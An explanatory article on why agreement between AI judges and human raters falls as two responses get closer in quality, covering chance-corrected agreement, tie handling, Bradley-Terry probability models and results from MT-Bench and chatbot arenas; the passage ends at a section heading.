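# How agreement between AI judges and humans falls as two responses get closer in quality

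## AI judges, human raters and what a quality gap is

An AI judge is a language model that rates the responses of other AI systems. Most often it receives a question and two responses and picks the better one, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers rely on these judgments largely because they often match people's choices. Agreement is high when one response is plainly better, but it falls as the two responses get closer in quality, and on the closest pairs it approaches the level expected by chance. How far it falls, and why, depends a good deal on how researchers measure agreement and closeness, and neither has a single accepted measure.

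### What an AI judge does and why developers use one

Setting up a judge takes little more than a written instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. Its prompt, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), tells the model to act impartially, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, explain itself briefly and end with a verdict for response A, response B or a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also counts reward models as AI judges. A reward model learns from many human choices to give each response a single score, and the response with the higher score wins.

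AI judges are faster and cheaper than human raters, and a developer may want thousands of comparisons for every new version of a model. Public rankings also depend on AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such ranking, in which AI judges compare two submissions for the same workplace task and either choose the one they prefer or declare a tie. The company then converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

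Judges also label training data. A developer generates several responses to a prompt, has a judge pick a better and a worse one, and trains a model to write more like the better one. The quality gap between the two responses affects how well this training works. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model of that name, found that using better models to write the responses brought no improvement over the developers' older data, but deliberately widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses did. One possible explanation is that strong models write responses too similar in quality for a model to learn much from the choice between them.

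A judge can score each response alone instead of comparing two side by side. Separate scoring scales better, since a hundred models need 100 sets of scores but form 4,950 pairs. But the scores are coarse and can leave many pairs tied. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs when it saw them one at a time. When it saw them side by side, it almost always picked a winner, even though the prompt allowed a tie.

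A judge's choice of a winner is weak evidence of a real difference in quality, though. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired responses average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, but still picked winners when comparing them directly. Pairwise choices are also easier to sway than separate scores. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that appeal to judges without improving the response, about 35% of pairwise choices flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores.

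### How researchers measure agreement

The agreement rate is the share of response pairs on which two raters give the same answer. The rate expected by chance depends on which answers are allowed. A judge that picks at random among A, B and "tie" will match a person 33% of the time, or 50% if ties aren't allowed. An agreement rate of 55% is therefore well above chance with ties but barely above it without them.

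Chance-corrected coefficients put both settings on one scale. The most common for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The chance term comes from how often each rater uses each answer. If two raters both choose A 80% of the time, they will coincide on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs even if neither has read the responses. The same 85% raw agreement can therefore stand for very different kappas:

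| How often both raters use each answer | Chance agreement | Kappa at 85% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and tie, a third each | 33% | 0.78 |
| A and B, half each | 50% | 0.70 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 68% | 0.53 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 82% | 0.17 |

Answers are lopsided when, for example, response A always comes from the stronger model. Shuffling the order removes most of the imbalance, but correcting for chance can still lower the agreement score considerably when both answers are used equally often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 and attributes the difference to one dominant category, but 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.60 even with two evenly used answers. The correction is smaller when raw agreement is very high. An AI grader in *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, matched human pass-or-fail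 verdicts 96.2% of the time, where chance alone would give 57.6%, for a kappa of 0.91.

How ties are counted can change the figures just as much. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge's scores agreed with 72.4% of the human votes that named a winner. When ties counted as a third answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, and kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28.

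Leaving out ties probably also explains a much larger discrepancy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, goes with a kappa of only about 0.48. The paper attributes this to a chance level near one third, but 85% agreement at that chance level gives a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called ties. A kappa of 0.48 at the same chance level corresponds to raw agreement of 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured with ties included.

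Leaving ties out also removes many of the closest pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% where the two models were nearly level. People also disagree about ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) used the votes of five annotators as its human standard, and in 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68.

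Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Randolph's kappa assumes that all answers are equally likely, while Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters, uses the answer frequencies in the data. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that such coefficients were developed to check human raters and correct for random agreement. Machine errors, however, tend to be systematic. A judge that always favors the longer response could get a fairly high kappa on any data where people also tend to prefer longer responses.

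### Four measures of the quality gap

There is no direct way to read off how much better one response is than another, so studies use stand-ins.

Zheng and colleagues grouped pairs of responses by the models that wrote them and measured the quality gap as the difference between the two models' win rates. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This method needs no extra labels, but it gives every pair from the same two models the same gap, even when the weaker model happened to write the better response. An average can hide large differences between subjects. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 had a win rate of 63.8% in mathematics against 18.0% for Vicuna-13B, a smaller model, but in the humanities the rates were 53.8% and 47.5%. Win rates also don't measure the margin of each win, so a model whose responses are always slightly better wins every comparison.

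Preference strength describes an individual pair of responses. Annotators say whether the response they chose is slightly or much better, as they did for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. For the HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators instead scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. People use such scales differently. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers flagged invented content in AI-made graphics as minor or major, and the share of images each designer marked "major" ranged from 3% to 26%. One annotator's grade also gives no information about whether another annotator would choose the same response.

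A reward margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses. It can be computed for any pair and is much finer than two or three verbal grades. In the most common type of reward model, the margin converts into an estimated probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, with zero meaning even odds. This estimate can be badly overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found that on pairs most MultiPref annotators called ties, the reward model Skywork gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where people agreed on a winner. Reward models also use different units, so a margin of 2 may mean different things in different models.

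When several people rate the same pair, researchers can also use the split of their votes. Elangovan and colleagues group items by the share of raters who side with the majority, so a three-to-two vote counts as 60%. This measure is noisy with small panels. Three people who each vote by coin toss will be unanimous a quarter of the time. A unanimous vote also shows only which response people prefer, not by how much. A divided vote is even harder to interpret because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the same level of disagreement can come from careless or random ratings, a weak preference that everyone shares, or groups with firm, incompatible tastes.

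### Why a divided panel does not imply a small gap

Only a weak shared preference is a small quality gap in the ordinary sense. Responses that differ a great deal can divide people just as evenly. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other answers in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Annotators split according to how much detail they like.

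Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Factors such as length, complexity or a vague prompt contributed to more than three quarters of the disagreements. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

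Raters can also agree when the quality gap is tiny. If two summaries are identical except that one misspells the author's name, careful readers will all choose the one with the correct spelling.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to compare responses in 21 cases on which AI judges had disagreed. The seven agreed 92.8% of the time on how the responses differed (which was more specific, for instance) but only 57.6% of the time on which was better. They saw much the same differences but apparently weighted them differently. Because the researchers chose contentious cases, the 57.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it does show that people can split almost evenly on which response is better even when they all recognize the same differences.

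AI judges handle near-ties and pairs that divide people differently. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on one, 42.6% of the pairs that people agreed were ties, and 73.8% of the pairs that divided people. It therefore detected near-ties to some extent, but it named a winner about as often when people were divided as when they agreed on one. On HelpSteer2 the three figures were closer together, at 64.6%, 51.9% and 57.3%. Reward margins were no better at identifying divisive pairs, and using a small margin to predict that raters would disagree worked slightly worse than guessing.

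### Judge error or no settled answer

Agreement may fall on close pairs because the judge is wrong or because people themselves disagree about which response is better. If each pair has only one human vote, the agreement rate is not enough to tell which. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 60% of near-ties. Almost everyone might prefer the same response in each pair, with the judge picking the other one 40% of the time. Or people might split 60 to 40 on every pair, in which case even a judge that always sides with the majority would match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

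*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three influences on human votes: real differences in how raters understand the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of forced choice, where raters must pick one option even when they find more than one reasonable. A rater who thinks two responses are equally good, and has no "tie" button, will pick one for no particular reason. If the AI judge picks the other, the record shows a disagreement even though their assessments may have been the same.

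Collecting several votes per pair helps only if researchers keep the votes separate. Researchers usually merge them into one label, by majority or median, and count every departure from it as the judge's error. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that, on disputed items, this makes it hard to tell how much of the shortfall in agreement comes from the judge. The merged label can also mislead a developer who is choosing between judges. In an experiment on rating toxic comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge with the best conventional agreement score performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

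## What probability predicts for close pairs

Agreement would fall on close pairs even if an AI judge never made a mistake. As the quality gap shrinks, it becomes harder to predict which response a given person will choose, and no judge can reliably match a vote that is close to a coin toss. A simple probability model shows the size of this effect and how much of the remaining drop in agreement comes from the judge.

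### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model of such choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It assigns each response a score, and a person picks the better of two responses with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d, the difference between the two scores, is the quality gap. A gap of zero gives even odds. With a gap of 1, the better response gets 73% of the votes, and with a gap of 3 it gets 95%. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so two excellent responses can be exactly as close as two terrible ones.

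Gaps from about 0.5 to 3 cover a plausible range. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulated annotators who picked the wrong response between 5% and 38% of the time, which the paper describes as realistic. An error rate of 5% corresponds to a gap of about 2.9, and 38% to a gap of about 0.5.

Two people who vote independently agree if both pick the better response or both pick the worse one:

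human-human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that picks the better response with probability q agrees with one person at a rate of

judge-human agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

"Better" here means the response that most people would choose. A perfect judge always picks it, so q is 1 and the judge's agreement with one person is p.

| Quality gap d | Two people agree | Perfect judge and one person | Judge that is right 80% of the time and one person | Perfect judge and a majority of three people |
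|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 62% | 57% | 68% |
| 1 | 61% | 73% | 64% | 82% |
| 2 | 79% | 88% | 73% | 96% |
| 3 | 91% | 95% | 77% | 99% |

A perfect judge matches a person more often than a second person would, because only one of the two votes is unpredictable. This lead peaks at 12.5 percentage points, when three quarters of people prefer the same response. The judge that is right 80% of the time also agrees with people more often than they agree with each other at gaps of 0.5 and 1, but less often at gaps of 2 and 3. Its accuracy is the same at every gap, while people's accuracy rises from below 80% on close pairs to above 80% on clear-cut ones.

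### Splitting the shortfall

The distance between a judge's agreement rate and 100% has two parts:

shortfall = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(1 − q)

The first part is the disagreement that even a perfect judge would have with people, because a share 1 − p of them pick the worse response. The second part is the disagreement added by the judge's own errors, which happen at a rate of 1 − q. Each error lowers the chance of agreement from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1, because the judge then agrees only with the people who also picked the worse response.

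For the judge that is right 80% of the time, agreement with people falls 23 points short of 100% at a gap of 3, with 5 of those points coming from people and 18 from the judge. At a gap of 0.5, the shortfall is 43 points, with 38 from people and 5 from the judge. The judge's error rate is the same for both pairs, but it accounts for about four fifths of the shortfall on the clear-cut pair and about a ninth on the close one.

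On a true tie, 2p − 1 is zero, so the judge's part drops out of the formula. An excellent judge, a coin toss and a program that always answers "A" will all agree with people 50% of the time. Agreement on ties therefore gives no information about the judge, and agreement on near-ties gives only a little. At a gap of 0.1, a perfect judge would score 52.5%, which is 2.5 points above a coin toss. It takes about 1,500 votes to bring the usual 95% margin of error down to that size.

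Real judges probably make more mistakes on close pairs, as people do. If a judge is exactly as reliable as one person at every quality gap, it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. In that case, human disagreement accounts for 80% of the shortfall from perfect agreement at a gap of 0.5 and 52% at a gap of 3.

### How a pooled label raises the ceiling

A judge's average agreement with a single person cannot exceed p, but its agreement with a pooled label can. A majority of three people picks the better response with probability 3p² − 2p³. At a gap of 0.5, a perfect judge would match one person 62% of the time, a majority of three 68%, a majority of five 72% and a majority of 25 about 90%.

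This makes it misleading to compare a judge's agreement with a pooled label to the agreement between two individuals. If a judge is exactly as reliable as one person, at a gap of 2 it will match a majority of three 85% of the time, while two people will match each other only 79% of the time. The judge therefore appears six points better than people when it is equally reliable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* corrects for this with a matched human baseline, which scores one held-out person against the pooled label of the others. In this example, a fourth person would also score 85% against the majority of three. Comparing the two kinds of agreement is one reason judges can appear to outperform people on disputed items.

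Large panels can make the gap between the two ceilings very wide. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of second-language speech. A single rater's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the panel's average, but a perfect scorer could have reached about 0.99. A system that passes 0.62 has outperformed a typical rater but may still be far from the best possible score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore estimates both ceilings, one for a typical rater and a stricter one for an ideal model.

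Even without pooling, human-human agreement understates how well a judge can match people. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that answers A matches two of the three votes. On MT-Bench, with ties excluded, human-human agreement was 81% to 82%, and GPT-4 matched people 85% of the time. Zheng and colleagues treated the 90% to 91% agreement between individual people and the human majority as the upper bound for any judge. That bound is probably somewhat too high, since the majority appears to include the vote being compared with it. Three people tossing coins match their own majority 75% of the time on average, although no judge could match them more than 50% of the time in the long run.

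### Taste, momentary noise and hidden ties

The Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as random, like the toss of a weighted coin. But an even split can also occur when voters have firm, opposing tastes, or when they must choose between two responses they all consider equal.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. The votes determine only the overall lean, μ = 2p − 1, and two independent raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2 whatever the cause. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. At a gap of 0.5, the better response gets 62% of the votes, but the same result would occur if 24% of people preferred it and the other 76% had no preference and picked at random.

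The agreement formulas therefore still hold when people have lasting differences of taste, but the 1 − p term means something different. Nobody could predict the votes a judge misses if they came from whims, but a judge that knew each person's preferences could match every vote if the differences came from taste. A judge that gave everybody the same verdict would still miss some.

Asking the same people twice shows whether disagreement comes from whims or from lasting differences in taste. A person who chooses on a whim will disagree with their own earlier answer as often as with a stranger's, while a person with a firm preference will repeat it. In an evenly divided population with firm tastes, two different people disagree 50% of the time, and a person never disagrees with their own earlier answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates is exactly half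 the variance in people's lasting leanings. This assumes that people answer afresh the second time. Raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are.

Repeated questions cannot reveal hidden ties, because a person with no preference looks just like one who chooses on a whim. That requires a "tie" option, and the Bradley-Terry model then needs an extra term. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

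probability that the better response wins = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

probability that the worse response wins = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to the original. When θ is 2 and the gap is zero, people split equally among A, B and "tie". At a gap of 2, they choose the better response 79% of the time, the worse one 6% and a tie 15%. Human-human agreement rises from 33% at a gap of zero to 65% at a gap of 2.

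When judges can call a tie, their agreement with people on true ties depends on how often they do so. If θ is 3, half of people will call a true tie a tie and a quarter will pick each side. A judge that always calls it a tie matches 50% of them, while one that always picks a side matches only 25%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of preferences about advertising in AI responses, found large differences in how often eight AI judges used the tie option, which affected both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

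Removing the tie option also makes a fitted model underestimate the quality gap if people with no preference pick at random, as Liu and colleagues prove. For a true gap of 1, the model estimates 0.90 when θ is 2 and 0.58 when θ is 5, where a larger θ means more ties.

Both versions of the model must give a gap of zero to any pair that splits the vote evenly, so neither can show that the two responses are very different. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that reward models predict large margins for divisive pairs, even when trained on every annotator's individual vote.

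### Biases of the judge and shared cues

Many of the judge's errors are systematic, but using a single q for all pairs at a given gap treats them as random. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a judge's score as the human score multiplied by a constant, plus a weighted sum of features such as length or formatting, in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*. They fitted the model to six AI judges on two datasets and found systematic differences between the judges and people. Correcting for these differences improved agreement.

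A bias of this kind lowers agreement most on close pairs. Suppose a judge weighs the quality gap twice as heavily as people do, but also adds one point to the longer response. At a gap of 2, it picks the better response 99% of the time if that response is longer and 95% if it is shorter. At a gap of 0.5, the figures are 88% and 50%. If the better response is longer in half the pairs, judge error lowers agreement by 2 points at the wider gap and 8 points at the narrower one. So the agreement lost to judge error can grow as responses get closer, though it falls to zero at a true tie. A preference for whichever response comes first would have a similar effect.

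Errors that all favor the same side also distort win rates more than the agreement rate suggests. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the judge separate success rates for comparisons that a model wins and those it loses. Suppose people prefer a model's responses 60% of the time and the judge agrees with them on 85% of comparisons. The measured win rate will be 75% if the judge's errors all favor the model and 45% if they all go against it. Without further assumptions, a judge with 85% agreement can reliably rank only models whose true win rates differ by more than 30 points.

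A bias that the judge shares with people, such as a preference for length, raises their agreement. That is useful if the aim is to predict what people prefer. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that making a judge ignore a feature that people also value could widen the gap between the judge and people. But if the aim is to find the factually correct response, a shared bias makes agreement misleading. Suppose the correct response is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and the judge and the people always choose the longer one. They agree on every pair, but each is right only 70% of the time. If they were just as accurate but their errors were independent, they would agree on 58% of pairs.

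Shared cues also complicate attempts to prove that a judge is more accurate than people. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that the average person's accuracy is at most the square root of human-human agreement, provided that people's correct answers are not negatively correlated. A model's accuracy is at least its agreement with the pooled label, provided that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. If both conditions hold and the model's agreement with the pooled label is higher than the square root of human-human agreement, the model is more accurate than the average person. A bias shared by the model and people can violate the second condition.

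The test also has little power on close pairs. At a gap of 0.5, humans agree with each other 53% of the time, so their accuracy could be as high as 73%. Even a perfect judge would match the majority vote of three humans only 68% of the time.

AI judges also share errors with one another. If three judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 78% of the time. Yet in *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight untrained judges was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences. Extra AI judges do not necessarily provide independent evidence, so a panel of them cannot replace a panel of people.

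### What data the split needs

One human vote per pair gives one equation with two unknowns, p and q. A second independent vote supplies the missing equation. If h is human-human agreement and a is judge-human agreement, and the pairs all have about the same gap, then

2p − 1 = √(2h − 1)

2q − 1 = (2a − 1) / √(2h − 1)

With the MT-Bench figures of 81% and 85%, p is 89% and q is 94%. Human disagreement would then account for about 11 points of GPT-4's 15-point shortfall from perfect agreement, and the judge for the other 4.

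But MT-Bench pairs do not all have the same gap in quality. Human-human agreement of 81% could come from pairs that are all moderately close, in which case a perfect judge would score 89%, or from a mixture of unanimous pairs and true ties, in which case it would score 81%. Since GPT-4 reached 85%, the true ceiling is presumably between 85% and 89%, so the judge's own errors account for 0 to 4 points of its disagreement with humans. More votes on each pair would narrow this range by showing how human disagreement is distributed across pairs.

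The estimate of q becomes unstable on the closest pairs, because h is near 50% and the formula divides by a number near zero. Suppose 500 near-ties, each with two human votes, have human-human agreement of 53% and judge-human agreement of 55%. The best estimate of q is 70%, but it ranges from 65% to 90% if human-human agreement shifts by up to one standard error in either direction.

Pooled labels require larger panels. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a matched human baseline needs at least four raters per item, because holding one out of a panel of three leaves only two to pool. Using separate groups of raters to sort items by disagreement and to measure agreement requires at least six. The number of raters also affects how precisely researchers can estimate the ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimated the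 lowest error rate any system could achieve when labeling emotions in text. The uncertainty range was about 0.05 wide for one dataset and 0.10 for another with sparser labels.

Finding out why people disagree takes even more data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs of responses on which disagreement came mainly from passing whims, lasting differences in taste, or ties that voters had no way to report. With 512 anonymous votes per pair, a rule for identifying the cause did little better than chance. The rule became reliable only when they added both repeated votes from the same people and votes with a tie option.

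Some questions can be answered with fewer votes per pair. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues can detect a consistent bias toward length from one vote per pair, because it combines evidence across many pairs. AI verdicts can also reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's win rate, but Dorner and colleagues prove that the reduction is at most half when the judge's agreement rate is no higher than that win rate.

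## Agreement when the gap is measured between models

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the first evidence that agreement rises with the quality gap. Six models, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, answered the 80 MT-Bench questions and a follow-up to each. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, then read two anonymous responses at a time and chose the better one or a tie, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

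### The MT-Bench results

On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The rates were 85% and 81% with ties excluded, and 66% and 63% with ties included. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other (66% and 67%).

The researchers also tested three judges on about 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. When ties were left out, GPT-4 matched 87% of the votes, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. Counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement to 64% and the other two judges' to 53% and 54%. Leaving out ties made the weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4 because it removed more of their verdicts. GPT-4 and the visitor both picked a winner in 63% of comparisons, compared with about half of comparisons for each of the other two judges.

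People also differ in how readily they call a tie. In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents on web-browsing tasks, raters disagreed largely because they used the tie option inconsistently. When the researchers removed the tie votes, agreement with the majority rose to 100%.

Zheng and colleagues plotted GPT-4's agreement with people for each pair of models against the difference between the two models' win rates. Agreement rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those furthest apart.

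The low end of this curve is uncertain. Six models form only 15 pairs, and the two rounds of questions produced about 1,700 comparisons in which GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, or roughly 115 per pair. With 115 comparisons, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The curve probably also understates the fall because it leaves out ties. GPT-4 contradicted itself more often when the models were close, and each contradiction counted as a tie. As a result, the close end of the curve is missing more of the comparisons that were difficult for GPT-4.

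There is no matching curve for agreement between humans. It may have fallen just as steeply between models close in quality, in which case we could conclude little about GPT-4 from the drop. The 81% average doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines close and distant models.

### How much of the rise is arithmetic

Agreement would rise with the gap between models even if the judge never read a response. If one model wins 90% of the human votes against another, a judge that always picks the stronger model will agree with 90% of those votes. AI judges don't see the models' names, but they could get much the same result by favoring whichever response is longer or more fluent.

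Public leaderboards usually give the gap in rating points instead of win rates. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of about 1.8 million Arena votes, converts a rating gap Δ into the stronger model's expected share of the votes, with a tie counted as half a win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a gap d of 1 is about 174 points. If there are no ties, the expected share is also how often a judge that always picks the stronger model would agree with humans.

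| Difference in head-to-head win rates | Rating gap | Judge that always picks the stronger model | Two people, if every question is equally close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 points | 70 | 60% | 52% |
| 40 points | 147 | 70% | 58% |
| 60 points | 241 | 80% | 68% |
| 80 points | 382 | 90% | 82% |

When two models are evenly matched, always picking the same one would agree with humans 50% of the time, so GPT-4's 70% agreement must come from telling individual responses apart. When one model is much stronger, always picking it matches human judgments almost as often as GPT-4 does. The agreement rates for these unequal pairs are the highest on the curve, but they provide the weakest evidence that GPT-4 can assess a particular response.

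Chance-corrected agreement exposes a judge that always picks the stronger model, because its kappa is 0 at every gap. Another check is to measure agreement only on the votes for the weaker model. If the stronger model wins 90 votes out of 100, a judge with 92% agreement may have agreed with only two of the ten votes for the weaker model.

The table uses head-to-head results, but Zheng and colleagues define a model's win rate as its average against all the other models, and the two measures can differ. In mathematics, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had similar average win rates (66.1% and 63.8%), partly because both failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was clearly better when the two were compared directly.

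Two models can have equal win rates even when their responses differ greatly in quality, since each may be much better on half the questions. Such clear-cut pairs are one likely reason that GPT-4's agreement with humans only fell to 70%. Sorting the pairs by how strongly people agreed on each one, instead of by model, avoids this problem.

There is some evidence that AI judges favor the stronger model more than people do. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight AI judges each compare about 25,000 pairs of responses from 55 models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ratings calculated from the judges' verdicts tended to be higher than those from human votes for strong models and lower for weak models.

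This pattern could mean that the judges were responding to general signs of a strong model, but a perfect judge, which always picks the response most people prefer, would also produce it. If 70% of people prefer the stronger model's response on every question, that model wins 70% of human votes and 100% of the judge's verdicts.

The judges' scores contain some information about how close two responses are, which their verdicts omit. Kargi and Salinas had the judges score responses on a ten-point scale. When both models were in the top quarter of the human rankings, the median difference in scores was about 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 when one was in the top quarter and the other in the bottom. Giving narrow wins less weight than decisive ones brought the ratings much closer to those from human votes.

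### A study in which agreement barely changed

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, measured the gap between individual texts. While testing a method for generating varied arguments, they checked whether their judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with people about which arguments were persuasive. A single model wrote all the arguments, so the judge couldn't do well just by favoring a stronger model.

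The researchers showed each participant ten of 50 pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and asked which argument in each pair was more persuasive, without allowing ties. They kept the answers of the 288 people who passed both attention checks, which gave about 58 votes per pair. They sorted the pairs by the difference in the arguments' Bradley-Terry scores, which they had calculated from 50,000 earlier comparisons by the same judge.

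| Gap in the judge's scores | Pairs | Judge agreed with the human majority | Two people agreed | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (below 1) | 17 | 71% | 58% | 67% |
| Medium (1 to 2) | 17 | 71% | 52% | 59% |
| Large (2 or more) | 16 | 75% | 58% | 69% |

The judge agreed with the majority on 12 pairs in each group, and the large-gap group has a higher percentage only because it has one fewer pair. A real trend could easily go undetected in groups this small, because the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 17 runs from about 47% to 87%.

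The choice of measure probably matters more. The gaps measure how differently GPT-5-mini scored the arguments, and people apparently judged them differently, since they agreed with each other no more often on the large-gap pairs than on the small-gap ones. Length may be part of the reason. In the main set of arguments on this topic, length alone accounted for about 48% of the variation in the judge's scores, so many of the large gaps may have been differences in length that mattered less to people.

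The scores were also imprecise. With 5,000 arguments and 50,000 comparisons, each argument appeared in only about 20, so some pairs probably ended up in the wrong group. The correlation between the judge's choices and the share of people who preferred each argument was 0.66 for the large-gap pairs and 0.49 overall, which is one sign that the gap did matter.

Kargi and Salinas found that a judge's agreement with people generally rose with the difference between the judge's scores. But on ComparIA, the French government's chatbot comparison site, this relationship nearly disappeared for two of their judges, both Qwen models.

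People also disagree a great deal about persuasiveness. Across all 50 pairs, two participants agreed only 56% of the time. In the medium-gap group, the majority averaged 59%, close to the 55% average that 58 coin tosses would produce, so the majority on some of these pairs may be due to chance.

The judge agreed with the majority on 72% of all pairs, compared with about 65% for the average participant. Bamberger and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with the other participants at least as well as the person it replaced in 84% of comparisons. Even a coin toss would score about 67% on this second measure, because the judge does worse than the person only when it sides with the minority and the person sides with the majority.

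### Newer arenas and closer models

Agreement has been lower in recent studies based on arena votes. The eight judges that Kargi and Salinas tested matched 72% to 78% of votes when both the judge and the voter picked a winner, compared with 87% for GPT-4 in 2023. With ties included, they matched 44% to 49%, compared with GPT-4's 64%. People called a tie in about 40% of the comparisons, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when to call a tie.

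Part of the drop in agreement may be because the models are closer in quality. Kargi and Salinas repeated their test with seven of the judges on a newer set of LMArena votes. Kappa fell for six of the seven, and the average fell from 0.19 to 0.16. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, used the same newer votes but kept only the 20 models with the most comparisons, which they describe as stronger and much closer together. Kappa was between 0.08 and 0.17 for the ten judge setups they tried.

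Lushtaku and colleagues did little better than the AI judges when they rated 200 comparisons themselves. Their kappa with the original voters was 0.2. The paper describes the AI judges as outperforming this figure, but none of the kappas it reports for them is higher. The samples differed, since the researchers rated French as well as English prompts, but both results suggest that a single arena vote between strong models is hard for people or AI judges to predict.

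Judges also find it harder to rank models that are close in strength. With 55 models of widely varying strength, the judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.87 to 0.98. With the 20 closer models, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.78. When models vary widely in strength, a judge can be wrong about many individual responses and still rank the models well, because its errors partly cancel out and the differences between models are large.

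These comparisons don't isolate the effect of closeness. The newer votes involve different prompts, some of them longer, and the 2023 figures come from a different judge. A cleaner test would use the same judge and prompts throughout and report both judge-human and human-human agreement for each pair of models.

### Recent judges on data analysis

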